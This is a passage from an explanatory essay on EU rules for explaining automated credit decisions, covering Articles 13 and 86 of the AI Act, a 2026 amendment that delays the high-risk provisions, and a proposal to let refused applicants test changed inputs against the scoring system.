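Article 13 therefore benefits the bank and, through it, the loan officer, but gives the applicant nothing directly. Article 86 is for her, and it goes further than the GDPR in one respect by also covering decisions an officer makes based on the system's output. It applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

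The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the sections on high-risk systems, including Article 13, but not Article 86. As of December 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not. It is doubtful whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

For high-risk systems on the market or in use before the new date, the amended act covers operators only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means that a bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged would owe applicants no explanation under Article 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit duties such as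 those in Article 13 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the act, so a standard could in principle specify how to test whether deployers understand a system's output. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of these official standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

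### Intelligible to whom?

None of these provisions requires anyone to test whether the recipient has understood. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In a dispute, an authority or a judge would usually decide whether it does by reading it, but a text that seems clear to a judge can still mislead an applicant. The Working Party's guidelines on transparency suggest user panels and readability tests for organisations that are unsure whether people will understand their information, but don't require either.

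The refused applicant's letter shows the gap. Suppose her income rises to 60,000 but she misses a third payment. She remembers that 60,000 would have been enough, so she expects approval. The card gives her 12 − 9 + 2 = 5 points, and the bank refuses her again. The first letter may have met the court's standard, since it was accurate, short and easy to read, but she would have got this case wrong in a prediction test.

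Lawmakers have moved further from requiring that staff reach a given level of understanding. The AI Act originally obliged providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the 2026 amendment, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A bank could comply by holding a training course, even if no loan officer could predict any of the system's decisions afterwards.

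The provisions don't give anyone the power to retrain a model either. A person can have wrong data corrected under the GDPR and can contest an automated decision before a human, but neither right would change the card's penalty for a missed payment.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right that would bring the law closer to the experiments. People who were refused a loan, a job or a home could enter changed data into the system that refused them, see whether the result changed, and use what they found in an appeal. They wouldn't need a lawyer or a lawsuit, and the company wouldn't have to disclose how its model works. The applicant could try 60,000 with three missed payments herself and learn before reapplying that it wasn't enough. The paper bases its proposal on fairness, arguing that people should be able to gather their own evidence, and doesn't claim to show that they would win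 more appeals.
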